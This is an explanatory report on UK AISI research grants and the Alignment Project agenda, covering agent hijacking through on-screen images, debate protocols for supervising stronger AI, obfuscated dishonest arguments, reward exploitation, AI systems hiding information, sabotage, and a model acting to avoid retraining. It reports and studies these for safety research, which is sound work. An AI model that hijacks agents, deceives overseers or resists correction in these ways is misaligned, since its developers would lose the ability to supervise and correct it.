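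They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned higher rewards. The table below gives the outcome as a percentage, where 0 is the lowest total reward the game allows and 100 is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk (enough players must pay to avert a disaster) | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource (players can exhaust a shared stock) | 91% | 15% |

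Selfish instructions won out in all three games when the groups were large. Some small groups consist entirely of cooperative players by chance, and these can do so well that other users copy them, which is probably why cooperation lasted better in the first and third games. Real assistants might fare better than the simulated ones, which could not communicate, recognise one another or build a reputation. Willis and colleagues present the results as a warning about risks and differences between models, not a precise forecast.

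It is unclear whether AISI paid for this work. The 2026 paper credits grant UKRI849 from EPSRC, which helped run AISI's scheme, but its acknowledgement does not mention AISI. The earlier paper credits a doctoral training centre and a studentship funded by EPSRC and the telecom company BT. Applications to AISI closed in late November 2024, so Du's group must have been well into this line of research when it applied. If UKRI849 is the AISI award, the money helped the group make a real advance on a question it had already chosen, by extending its method from pairs of players to groups of hundreds.

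### Agents that operate a computer

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi of Oxford proposed to study agents that use a computer much as a person does, sending emails or making bank transactions for their owner. In Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Bibi listed the aims as new ways to evaluate such agents, finding the points at which someone could attack them, and working towards certifying and defending them. (The article mistakes AISI's announcement of the grants for a national strategy.)

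One paper, *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), relates to the second of these aims. It showed that outsiders can hijack agents of this kind through images on the screen. It discusses possible defences but leaves them for later work, so it does not get as far as certification. The acknowledgements list the "UK AISI Fast Grant" as support for Bibi. This is probably the same award, since the systemic scheme was first called "Fast grants".

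The timing makes it hard to credit the grant with much of the research. The paper first appeared in March 2025, weeks after the earliest planned start date and before AISI had announced the winners. Its reference list includes web pages that the team consulted on 20 January. Bibi was also one of six authors, and the acknowledgements name many other funders. The grant may have paid for Bibi's time on a later version or on work that followed, but the team had begun without it. Bibi implied this by describing the award as a step forward for "this important line of research".

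### Hard choices

Nick Hawes, who directs the Oxford Robotics Institute, and the philosopher Ruth Chang are applying an idea about values to the design of AI. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", whereas people usually assume that one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. *The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Law Faculty, gives the example of two job candidates with different strengths, who may be on a par without being equal.

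If the two candidates were exactly equal, one extra month of experience should make the first better than the second. Often it doesn't, and the employer finds the choice just as hard as before. An AI system that gives each option a single score cannot represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is larger. It will therefore pick a winner or declare a tie where a person would see a hard choice.

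Chang proposes that the machine stop and wait for a person to decide. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises two difficulties. First, Chang does not specify whether the proposal is for chatbots that give advice or for systems that act directly, such as those in cars. Second, it may be acceptable in some hard choices to pick arbitrarily, in which case the machine need not stop. The first difficulty seems more serious in practice, because a car deciding whether to swerve around a fox cannot wait for an answer the way a careers chatbot can. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) expected machines to take over this decision, among others.

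Hawes described the funded work as first steps towards decision-support AI that recognises hard choices and helps people structure them, a type of system that has time to ask its users for input. Chang had been writing about AI and human values for at least four years by then, so the philosophical side was not new. The grant's contribution may be bringing together a philosopher, a roboticist and an engineering researcher, Luigi Bonassi. No paper or working system that credits the grant has turned up so far.

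### Incidents, workplaces and hospitals

Much less information is available about the other projects, including three that look close to what AISI had asked for.

Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham set out to develop ways of investigating "systemic AI safety incidents" and learning from them. For decades, air accident investigators have looked beyond the part that broke to the airline's training, maintenance and working hours, and published their findings so that other airlines can use them. An equivalent system for AI would have to deal with evidence split between the organisation using a model and the company that built it. A brief search found no publications from the project, which is weak evidence that there are none.

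Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London, Work for AI Safety, studies the skills and arrangements that help a workplace counter systemic risks. AISI's summary of the work-related grants mentions training union members about AI risk. This probably refers to Neff's project, since the other two match the rest of the summary. Such training is a remedy outside the model, because workers who know what can go wrong may notice a problem that the model's developer never tested for.

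Haris Shuaib's project at Newton's Tree, CLIO, deals with integrating language models into clinical work and overseeing their use. It resembles the medical chatbot problem in AISI's call, and it easily fits the definition if "oversight" means a procedure for doctors to check answers and report bad ones.

A brief search for publications from Miceli-Barone's project on games also found none. The remaining 15 projects, including Neff's and Shuaib's, were not checked for published results, so they may have some. AISI's grants page, which seems to date from mid-2025, describes the projects as under way and lists no outputs. Its blog index runs to late October 2026 and has no entry presenting the projects' results or opening the second phase of larger grants.

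### How well the projects fit the call

Most of the 20 titles are compatible with the call's focus on society rather than on individual models. The three projects on work fit it well, as do Macrae's project on incidents and the Turing's project on disinformation and public disorder.

The project on hard choices fits worst. AISI summarised it as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory" that would help AI systems make safer and more aligned choices. This would change how the system itself works, and aligned choices are the subject of alignment research, which AISI later funded under a separate scheme. Chang sees it the same way, saying in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with an Oxford student newspaper, that AI is heading for misalignment and that the research is "a very small part" of the answer. The project could still be called systemic because it changes which decisions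 people keep for themselves, though almost any alignment method that asks for human input would then qualify.

The confidential computing project also fits the call poorly, but for a different reason. Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London are designing a framework for running AI models privately and in separate compartments, so that a person can, for example, send data to a model without exposing it to others. The framework doesn't change the trained model, so the call's main exclusion doesn't apply. But the call was about protecting infrastructure that society depends on, such as hospitals and power supplies, from the risks of AI, whereas AISI listed this project under "securing AI infrastructure", meaning the systems that AI runs on. The two overlap, since a hospital may need private computing to use AI safely. Still, this is computer security research that would fit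 in an ordinary EPSRC programme.

Bibi's project falls between these cases. Testing an agent for weaknesses resembles what AISI's own staff do with models, but the danger comes partly from the agent's access to email and bank accounts. The call had also invited work on infrastructure for agents, which could include certification. Whether the privacy project on photo locations counts as systemic depends on the remedy. AISI expected "sociotechnical solutions", but the simplest fix might be to train the model to refuse.

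Du's research best fits the word "systemic", because the harm arises from the group even when each agent does what its user asked. Willis and colleagues suggest reputation systems, communication channels and limits on what agents can do, all of which lie outside the model. But they also propose testing models before release and studying whether developers could train them to be more cooperative, which is model safety. Some of this overlap with model safety was probably unavoidable, because it would be odd to ask a research group to follow a problem as far as the model and then stop.

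### Newcomers and the use of the label

The 20 projects have 48 named leads. There is evidence of what the leads were doing beforehand for only three projects, and in all three they were continuing earlier work. Du's group had already built its method, Bibi and Torr's paper was well advanced before the announcement, and Chang had been writing about AI and values since at least 2021. Continuing earlier work is not improper in a scheme of one-year grants, since a team that starts from nothing will struggle to finish anything in 12 months.

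But these three projects are a poor sample of the portfolio. They come from Oxford and King's, and two are led by computer scientists who publish quickly and online. The people most likely to be new to AI safety are elsewhere in the list, among the workplace regulators, maritime robotics firms and specialists in local government or legal technology. A fair count would require checking the earlier publications of all 48 leads. Until then, it is reasonable to say that some of the funded work continued earlier research, but not that most of it did.

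The project titles give more complete evidence about the label, because all 20 are public. Only Macrae's includes the phrase "systemic AI safety". Three others use "systemic" or "systemically", and the remaining 16 use neither. Applicants could easily have added the phrase and had a reason to do so, so its absence suggests that most of them did not see it as the name of their subject. Its absence is also weak evidence against the suspicion that they had merely redescribed old projects in AISI's vocabulary, although they may have done that in the body of the application.

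The papers follow the same pattern. The phrase "systemic AI safety" does not appear in the main text of the 2026 paper from Du's group, which describes its subject as emergent behaviour in social dilemmas, a term from game theory. It is also absent from the abstract and conclusion of the paper by Aichberger and colleagues, who write about adversarial attacks and security. Both groups addressed the research communities they already belonged to. Two papers are too few to settle the matter, particularly when AISI's link to one of them is unconfirmed. The phrase would be most likely to appear in work from Macrae's project.

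## The research areas named by the Alignment Project

AISI wrote an agenda for the Alignment Project with two goals, eleven research areas and well over a hundred specific questions. In 2024, it had given applicants one broad heading and let them decide what belonged under it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had two goals: control, which means stopping harmful actions that AI systems attempt, and alignment, which means designing systems that don't attempt any. Those names appear in the version of the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, but not in the one on AISI's own site. The Forum version also describes The Alignment Project's choice of areas as deliberately weighted towards ones that AI safety researchers "currently underrate". A project needed to address only one of the goals. Applicants could also go outside the listed questions, and AISI pointed them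 to similar lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on control.

### The eleven areas

AISI gave each area its own page of problems and suggested reading. The table follows AISI's order, which runs roughly from the most theoretical area to the most empirical.

| Area | Central question |
|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | What could an AI system hide in its outputs or its workings, and what could an observer detect even in principle? |
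| Computational complexity theory | When can a person or a weaker AI provably supervise a stronger one, and when is that provably impossible? |
| Economic theory and game theory | What incentives would lead AI systems with aims of their own to act as people want? |
| Probabilistic methods | How can researchers estimate the chance of harmful behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests, and build systems that keep track of their own uncertainty? |
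| Learning theory | What determines how a trained model behaves in situations that its training did not cover? |
| Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning | When developers train a system by rewarding it, how can they tell whether it is doing the task or exploiting flaws in the reward? |
| Cognitive science | Where do the people who judge AI outputs go wrong, and how can a training process allow for their mistakes? |
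| Interpretability | What can researchers learn from a model's internal workings, such as whether it is lying, and will their methods work on future models? |
| Benchmark design and evaluation | How can researchers turn the abstract problems of alignment into tasks they can measure? |
| Methods for post-training and elicitation | How can developers adjust a model after its main training so that it behaves safely and shows what it can do? |
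| Empirical work on monitoring and red teaming | How well can people watch AI systems at work and test the safeguards around them? |

CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that helped fund the project, lists the same eleven areas in the same order in its French-language call, *Fonds d’alignement*.

### Areas named after the applicant

Most of these headings name disciplines rather than dangers such as deception, loss of control or flawed human supervision. AISI chose disciplines because it wanted to attract people from outside alignment research. It wrote in *The Alignment Project*, its notice in the government's directory of grants, that it hoped for experts "who may have never considered this topic before". A cryptographer who has never read a paper on AI deception can still recognise a cryptography problem. AISI also advised readers of the agenda to go straight to their own subject.

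The Alignment Project lists its research areas by discipline, but AISI's own alignment team proposed to organise its work using sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe. A safety case shows how claims depend on each other, and therefore what still has to be proved. The team also observed that many of the subproblems can be tackled in parallel and need different kinds of expertise. The list by discipline looks like a way to divide that work among people who don't need to see the whole plan.

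The rule holds best in the first half of the list. Information theory, economics and cognitive science have university departments and journals that exist independently of AI safety. Interpretability, benchmark design and post-training are specialisms within machine learning, and few people outside AI would list one of them as their subject. On the contents page of the forum version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the last heading breaks the rule altogether, because it is simply "AI Control", the name of one of the two goals.

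Arranging the agenda by discipline also spreads each problem across several pages. The pages on complexity theory, learning theory, probabilistic methods and interpretability all cover whether researchers can work out, from a model itself, the situations in which it would behave badly. Consistency training, in which developers train a model to give answers that agree with one another instead of relying on human labels, has a section under reinforcement learning, and almost the same text appears in AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*. An economist who followed AISI's advice and read only the economics page would not learn that psychologists had been asked about another part of the same problem.

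The headings are poor candidates for new fields, because fields such as game theory and cognitive science existed before AISI. If the agenda created any categories, they are either combinations, such as complexity theory applied to alignment, or the problems that recur under the headings.

### One problem under four headings

Scalable oversight is the problem that recurs most often. It is the search for ways for people or weaker systems to supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge without help. It comes up on at least seven of the eleven pages, although it is not one of the eleven headings.

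Suppose a model writes a large program for a bank, and no reviewer has time to read all of it. If the developer rewards the model whenever the program looks right, the model may learn to write programs that look right whether or not they work. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Here, a second model searches the program for faults, the first model answers, and the reviewer has to settle only the narrow point on which they still disagree.

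UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* frames this as a question about computing power. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require, can treat the reviewer as a small computer and the models as large ones. They can then look for rules under which the honest side wins, or prove that no such rules exist.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks what information a model would choose to reveal in a debate if it had aims other than the ones its developer intended, and under what assumptions debate would then fail. It also raises a complication that economists seldom meet. Unlike a company with a dishonest employee, a developer can change a model's preferences through further training, and a model that is aware of this may act to avoid the change.

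Human reviewers also get tired and tend to trust a confident tone. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* includes the question of whether people can tell which of two copies of a model is right when one points out flaws in the other's argument.

In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI asks researchers to implement one of the newer debate protocols with existing models and measure how well it works. It notes that published experiments have mostly used protocols close to the original form of debate, and that even with leading models it has been hard to show a benefit beyond a minimal exchange of two turns.

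Each discipline deals with a different way the bank's review could fail. The reviewer could fall for a confident tone even if the rules of the debate were provably sound, and training could stop before the models had learned to debate honestly, however good the reviewer was. The agenda therefore needs results from several disciplines to fit together, but it doesn't say who would make sure they do.

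### Debate as a problem in complexity theory

AISI's questions are most precise in complexity theory, where researchers have since made the clearest progress. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and its conclusion follows only if every step is right. One step is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed, a judge who checks a single step at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. If an opponent is rewarded for exposing flaws and can locate the bad step, it will point the judge there, and one check is enough. The opponent gains nothing by pointing to a sound step, because the judge will see that it is sound. A proposer that expects such an opponent has no reason to offer a flawed argument.

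*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. For an argument of *s* steps, each a simple logical operation, the judge needs at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits. An argument of about 1,000 steps takes 13 bits, of which ten identify the step the opponent has named, one gives the result the proposer claimed at that step, and two give the inputs it used. An argument of a million steps takes 23. The paper also proves that the amount the judge reads grows this slowly for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the flaw.

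Real debaters may not find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics and other questions before a human judge. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, even when both sides knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

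Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none by claiming first that it has no prime factor below some number X, and then that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which nobody has found. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. They were more worried about the arguments in the physics debates, because those looked just like honest ones.

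In the 1,000-step argument, an opponent that can't locate the flaw can say only that one exists and that any given step has a 0.1% chance of being it. A judge who checks a step will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% of the time if the argument were sound. Debate fails whichever side the judge then takes. Siding with the opponent means also rejecting sound arguments, because a dishonest opponent can make the same vague complaint about any long argument, while siding with the proposer means accepting flawed ones.

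### What a theorem would have to show, and what researchers have proved

To solve this problem, a theorem would have to show that a proposer with a correct answer can win no matter what the opponent does (completeness), and that an honest opponent can beat a proposer with a wrong answer (soundness). It would also have to show that the honest side can do this without vastly more computing power than the dishonest side, and that the judge needs only a few checks.

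The first theorem about debate, which Irving and two co-authors published in 2018, met every requirement except the limit on computing power. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol, added that limit but required the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. This removed much of the appeal of debate, which was that the two sides could go straight to the disputed point.

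Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the short route but had the opponent estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The proposer then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose the proposer splits the 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100. The opponent believes there is one flaw but doesn't know where, so it gives each block a 90% chance of being sound. The proposer doesn't know where the flaw is either, and disputes the estimate for one block. That block is probably sound, in which case the estimate was off by only ten percentage points. The proposer then splits the block into ten, the opponent gives each smaller block a 99% chance, and its error falls to about one point. Because the proposer's reward depends on the size of the error,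 it gains very little from obfuscation.

The protocol puts honest proposers at a disadvantage. A dishonest opponent could give the same low estimates for a sound argument of this shape, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise a win only to proposers whose arguments are stable, so that small changes in the likelihood of the parts cannot greatly change the likelihood of the conclusion. An argument that depends on every one of 1,000 steps is about as unstable as an argument can be. The protocol protects the judge from the flawed version by giving up the guarantee of a win for the sound version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend as erring on the side of safety.

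The 2025 theorem is also an example of an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method becomes safe as resources such as data and training time grow without limit. For any error the developer is willing to tolerate, however small, an opponent of some finite size can keep a dishonest proposer within that error. But the size in the proof grows with the inverse square of the error, so cutting the error to a tenth may require an opponent 100 times as large. It also grows by a factor of at least eight for every extra part into which the proposer may split a claim, which contributes a factor of at least 64 with two parts and at least about a billion with ten. The theorem shows that enough computing power would make the method safe, but it gives developers little help in determining whether a particular training run has enough.

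AISI built much of its complexity page on this paper. It asked whether anyone could remove one of the factors in the opponent's size, or prove that none could be removed. It also asked whether the paper's definition of stability was right. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the definition made the main theorem wrong. They repaired the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

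In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a better protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The opponent can either dispute a part of the argument or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. If that objection is correct, the proposer loses.

In their example, a proposer claims that most published papers on a question support its answer, counting 66 of 99 in favour. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the answer, so the proposer must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that checks one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of catching a lie, which rises to about 95% after ten checks. If the proposer had counted only 50 of the 99, a single lie would be enough to create the majority, and a random check would catch it 2% of the time. In that case, the opponent should object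 to the claim's sensitivity.

This improves on the 2025 result in two ways. The guarantee now applies to each question separately, rather than only on average over many questions. Honesty is also now each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In the earlier protocol, the opponent's winning strategy could depend in a complicated way on the proposer's, which makes training harder.

Li and colleagues also proved that nobody can do much better without new assumptions. Their measure of sensitivity is 4 for the two-thirds majority, which matches the one-in-four chance of catching a lie. For a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, it is 1,000, and the chance is back to 0.1%. If no sturdier argument for the answer exists, the debaters need on the order of 1,000 queries to find the flaw under any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. Such a protocol can ask people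 questions but assumes nothing about how their answers are related. All earlier theory of debate treated human judgement this way.

By late 2026 theorists had largely settled what debate can do in this model. It works when the proposer can support its answer with overlapping evidence, but not when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning that one hidden flaw would invalidate. Barnes and Christiano had already suspected this when they wrote that judges could trust an argument if it was small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. Later work proved it in theorems that state the exact conditions.

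It is not known how many important arguments are robust in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to be common wherever people weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. Mathematical proofs and computer programs seem to support the second view, because one bad line can invalidate a proof or break a program, although a programmer can add overlapping evidence by writing many tests. No theorem will settle the question, and AISI asked for experiments on how much small changes disrupt a debate. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, it also asked for a collection of questions on which a dishonest debater could succeed by obfuscation. Such a collection would at least let researchers measure how often the problem arises.

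### Learning theory: whether good behaviour carries over

The debate theorems describe an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Developers have to reach it through training, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* warns that the guarantees hold only if training comes close enough. It also asks whether theory could show when a model has settled on a strategy that is better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall.

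A model that performs well in training may still behave differently afterwards. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on 10,000 questions that reviewers can check, and rewards every answer they mark as true. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the assistant gets full marks whether it follows the rule "tell the truth" or the rule "say what a reviewer will believe". The two rules give different answers only on questions that reviewers can't check, and the training data contains none of these. The developer therefore can't tell which rule the assistant has learned, however much data of this kind they collect.

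Which rule the model learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Choices such as the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the order of the data affect this bias. AISI complains that most current explanations are stories researchers tell after the fact. It wants theorists to work out which choices favour honest rules, ideally well enough to predict a failure before it happens.

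One of its sample questions is how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further for other purposes, and whether theory can set an upper limit on the rate. AISI also asks whether it is possible to limit what a system can do in the rare cases where it is still dishonest. A method that makes a model honest 99.9% of the time still leaves 1,000 dishonest answers in a million, and in some settings a single one could do great harm.

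AISI divided the 59 questions on this page into established ones and 27 on which it knew of no earlier work. That count reflects only the work AISI's staff had come across. Some of the established questions have no obvious link to safety. For example, AISI asks why batch normalisation, a standard technique for making training more stable, works so well. Machine learning theorists have studied this since about 2018, and one who won a grant for it could continue much the same research.

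### Mechanism design: unknown options

In mechanism design, economists invent rules that lead people pursuing their own interests to produce the result the designer wants. Pay is the simplest case. AISI starts from a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who proved that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker can do, the safest contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

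For example, suppose an employer offers a worker 20% of output. The employer knows of one option, which produces £100 and costs the worker £10 of effort, leaving the worker £10 better off. The worker may have other options the employer has never thought of, but will take one only if it is worth at least £10 to them after effort. At 20%, that requires output of at least £50, so the employer is sure to keep at least £40 without knowing what the other options are.

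This looks promising for AI, because developers don't know everything that an advanced system can do. But Carroll assumed that no option could severely harm the employer. Suppose the worker could take an effortless gamble with a 99% chance of producing £200 and a 1% chance of destroying £100,000. The worker, who shares the gains and can't pay for the loss, would expect to make almost £40 and so would take the gamble. The employer would lose more than £840 on average.

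UK AISI doesn't want to assume such options away, because it fears sabotage by AI systems. It asks which mechanism would be best when a principal (the employer in this example, the developer in AISI's case) has to accept a less useful system in exchange for a lower probability of harm. The question is precise enough for an economist to start on with familiar tools, and the answer might interest people who design contracts for banks or contractors. It's less clear how the answer would apply to a model, because a contract is designed for a worker whose wishes are given, whereas a developer tries to shape a model's wishes through training and can't be certain of having succeeded.

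### Cognitive science: when judges share a mistake

All the debate protocols end with a person checking one small claim, and the theorems assume that the person's answer is correct. This assumption would do little harm if people made only random mistakes, because a majority vote would correct most of them. If raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of 11 is right about 92% of the time, and a larger panel is right more often.

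Systematic errors don't cancel out in this way. If most people trust an answer more when it is crisp and confident, a panel of 1,000 will mostly make the same mistake as a panel of 11. Training a model on these raters' rewards makes the problem worse, because the model will learn to sound crisp and confident whether or not it is right. In a debate, a dishonest debater could also steer the argument towards questions that people usually get wrong. On the complexity page, UK AISI asks for a protocol that lets the opponent block such questions before they reach the judge.

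AISI's questions for psychologists are mostly about how to get better judgements from the same people. It asks whether it would help to give more weight to raters who say they are confident, or to let raters discuss an answer before they score it. It also asks whether raters given several weak AI assistants ignore them or follow them uncritically. Many of these questions come from existing research on group decisions, so psychologists can take them up easily. The new element is that the AI system being judged has more knowledge than the raters and will change in response to their judgements.

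AISI also wants people to stand in for AI systems in tests of debate, and in 2025 it asked for the first trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants. Trials with people can only approximate a method called cross-examination, because it requires copying the debater. Barnes and Christiano devised the method after finding that dishonest debaters won by making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant. It saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes the statement, so that the other side can question the copy later.

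### Why some areas are thin

AISI worked out some areas in much more detail than others. The learning theory page is by far the longest, at more than eight times the length of *Information Theory and Cryptography*. The pages on complexity theory and reinforcement learning are also detailed, and on the complexity page AISI discusses the weak points of individual theorems. *Probabilistic Methods* and *Interpretability* are short by comparison. *Probabilistic Methods* covers three fairly separate programmes: estimating rare events, building an AI that reasons like a cautious scientist, and translating informal arguments into formal logic.

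AISI told applicants not to treat length as a sign of importance. It said much of the difference in length came from what its staff and their collaborators had been working on. The forum version names AISI's alignment and control teams and gives scalable oversight and debate as the example. This explanation fits the complexity page well. Geoffrey Irving was at AISI when he worked on prover-estimator debate, and nine of the ten questions in the page's opening section on debate name that protocol.

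It also means that the agenda doesn't represent alignment research as a whole well. Interpretability has one of the shorter pages, although several AI companies have teams devoted to it, while debate, which far fewer people work on, comes up in most of the document. That is consistent with AISI's aim of supporting underrated areas, but funders also tend to think their own specialism is underrated. The unevenness also meant that a cryptographer had to do more to find a problem to work on than a complexity theorist, who could take a ready-made one from the agenda.

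AISI promised to bring the thinner areas up to the same level in future versions, though it may have little reason to do so soon. It at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later announced on the scheme's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

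## The Alignment Project's funders, selection and sixty awards

AISI's staff wrote the agenda, but other governments, AI companies, philanthropies and investors helped pay for the research. The UK government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. On 20 February 2026 it announced six more partners, total funding of over £27 million and grants for 60 projects.

### Who joined and what they gave

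OpenAI made the largest contribution with a published figure, $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is almost half of the £12 million the fund gained between the two announcements, and about a fifth of the total. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the start, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, names Anthropic as a second source of computing but gives no amount.

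| Partner | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2025 | Grants and staff time; no separate figure found |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | July 2025 | A national call; $1 million for four Canadian projects |
| AWS | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing; no figure found |
| Schmidt Sciences, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | July 2025 | No figure found |
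| Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | No figure found |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Helps to administer OpenAI's grant |
| Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | No figure found |

It is unclear whether the AWS credits were part of the original £15 million or came on top of it. The government described them as a separate kind of support, alongside grants and venture capital. AISI told applicants it had £15 million to distribute, which suggests cash, but it never gave a breakdown.

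Canada contributed through its own call, from which CIFAR funded four projects. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, put each grant at $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. If these are Canadian dollars, as is presumably the case, each grant is worth roughly £90,000. Four grants would cost $660,000 a year, so the $1 million CIFAR committed would cover the first year and about half of the second if all of it went to grants.

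Companies could also apply to the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute told applicants that universities and non-profits would typically receive grants, while companies might receive venture capital in exchange for equity. Under UK subsidy rules, a company that had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years might be ineligible for a grant. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post aimed at founders, offered between $100,000 and $1–2 million and listed Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as a collaborator. All the winners described below are universities, research institutes or non-profits, so it is unclear how many start-ups received venture capital this way.

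MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a biography on the research training programme's website, refers to "the £30m Alignment Project", a total £3 million higher than AISI's own figure. Holness-Tofts led strategy and operations for the fund at AISI and later co-founded Resolution, a research non-profit whose team includes people from AISI's alignment team. The extra £3 million could be rounding, later contributions or computing credits that AISI left out of its figure.

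Even £15 million was a lot for alignment research. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder (and Transformer's own main funder), spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in all of 2024. The Alignment Project started with about $20 million and had roughly $36 million by February 2026, at the exchange rate OpenAI used. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, was spending more than either of them on one programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI.

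### How AISI got from 800 applications to 60

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send an expression of interest. They could use up to 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, and had to choose their proposal's main research area. AISI therefore knows how many people applied under each of its eleven areas, which would be good evidence of which ones attracted researchers, but it does not appear to have published those numbers.

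The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI staff, acting as research sponsors, reviewed the eligible applications against five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether anyone could use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to meet all five.

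AISI shortlisted 101 proposals. Each team then had about a month to work with its sponsor on the research plan and budget. A panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to improve.

| Stage | Proposals left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | Over 800 | |
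| Shortlist | 101 | At most 12.6% |
| Awards | 60 | 59% |

The overall success rate was at most 7.5%, close to the 6.7% for the systemic grants, but AISI's role differed. For the systemic grants, outside reviewers made the first cut and AISI chose the winners from their shortlist. In the Alignment Project, AISI's staff made the first cut, eliminating about 700 proposals, and the panel and board then eliminated 41 of the rest.

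They also had little time, because the AI Security Institute planned to tell applicants the outcome on 17 September, a week after the deadline. If most applications arrived near the deadline and staff kept to the timetable, they had to assess about 160 each working day. A reviewer can judge 500 words quickly in a familiar field, but not as easily when an economist or a physicist makes an unfamiliar kind of argument, and those were the people AISI most wanted to attract.

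The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applicants from the other 34 or so countries won nothing. Without the number of applications from each country, it is impossible to tell whether these applicants did worse than average or sent few proposals.

The average grant of £450,000 is £27 million divided by 60, and the real mean could be quite different. If the total includes £5 million of AWS credits, the mean in cash falls to about £367,000. Some of the money may also have gone into companies as investment. CIFAR presents the four Canadian projects as part of the Alignment Project without specifying whether they are among the 60. AISI announced 60 awards and later changed this to "over 60" on the project's home page. The Canadian projects may account for the difference,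 or AISI may have made a few late awards. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so many projects may have received far more or far less than the mean.

The length of a project could depend on who paid for it. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. It did not strictly enforce the shorter period. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports a two-year grant from AISI's parent department, enough for five full-time researchers.

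### Whether the partners shaped the research areas

OpenAI and Microsoft joined the coalition seven months after AISI published the list of research areas, too late to influence it as funders. Anthropic was a partner from the start, but the agenda doesn't look like one Anthropic would have written. At the launch, its co-founder Jack Clark stressed the need to understand how AI systems work, which is the purpose of interpretability research. Yet interpretability got one of the shorter pages, while the most detailed pages largely reflect the work of AISI's staff and collaborators.

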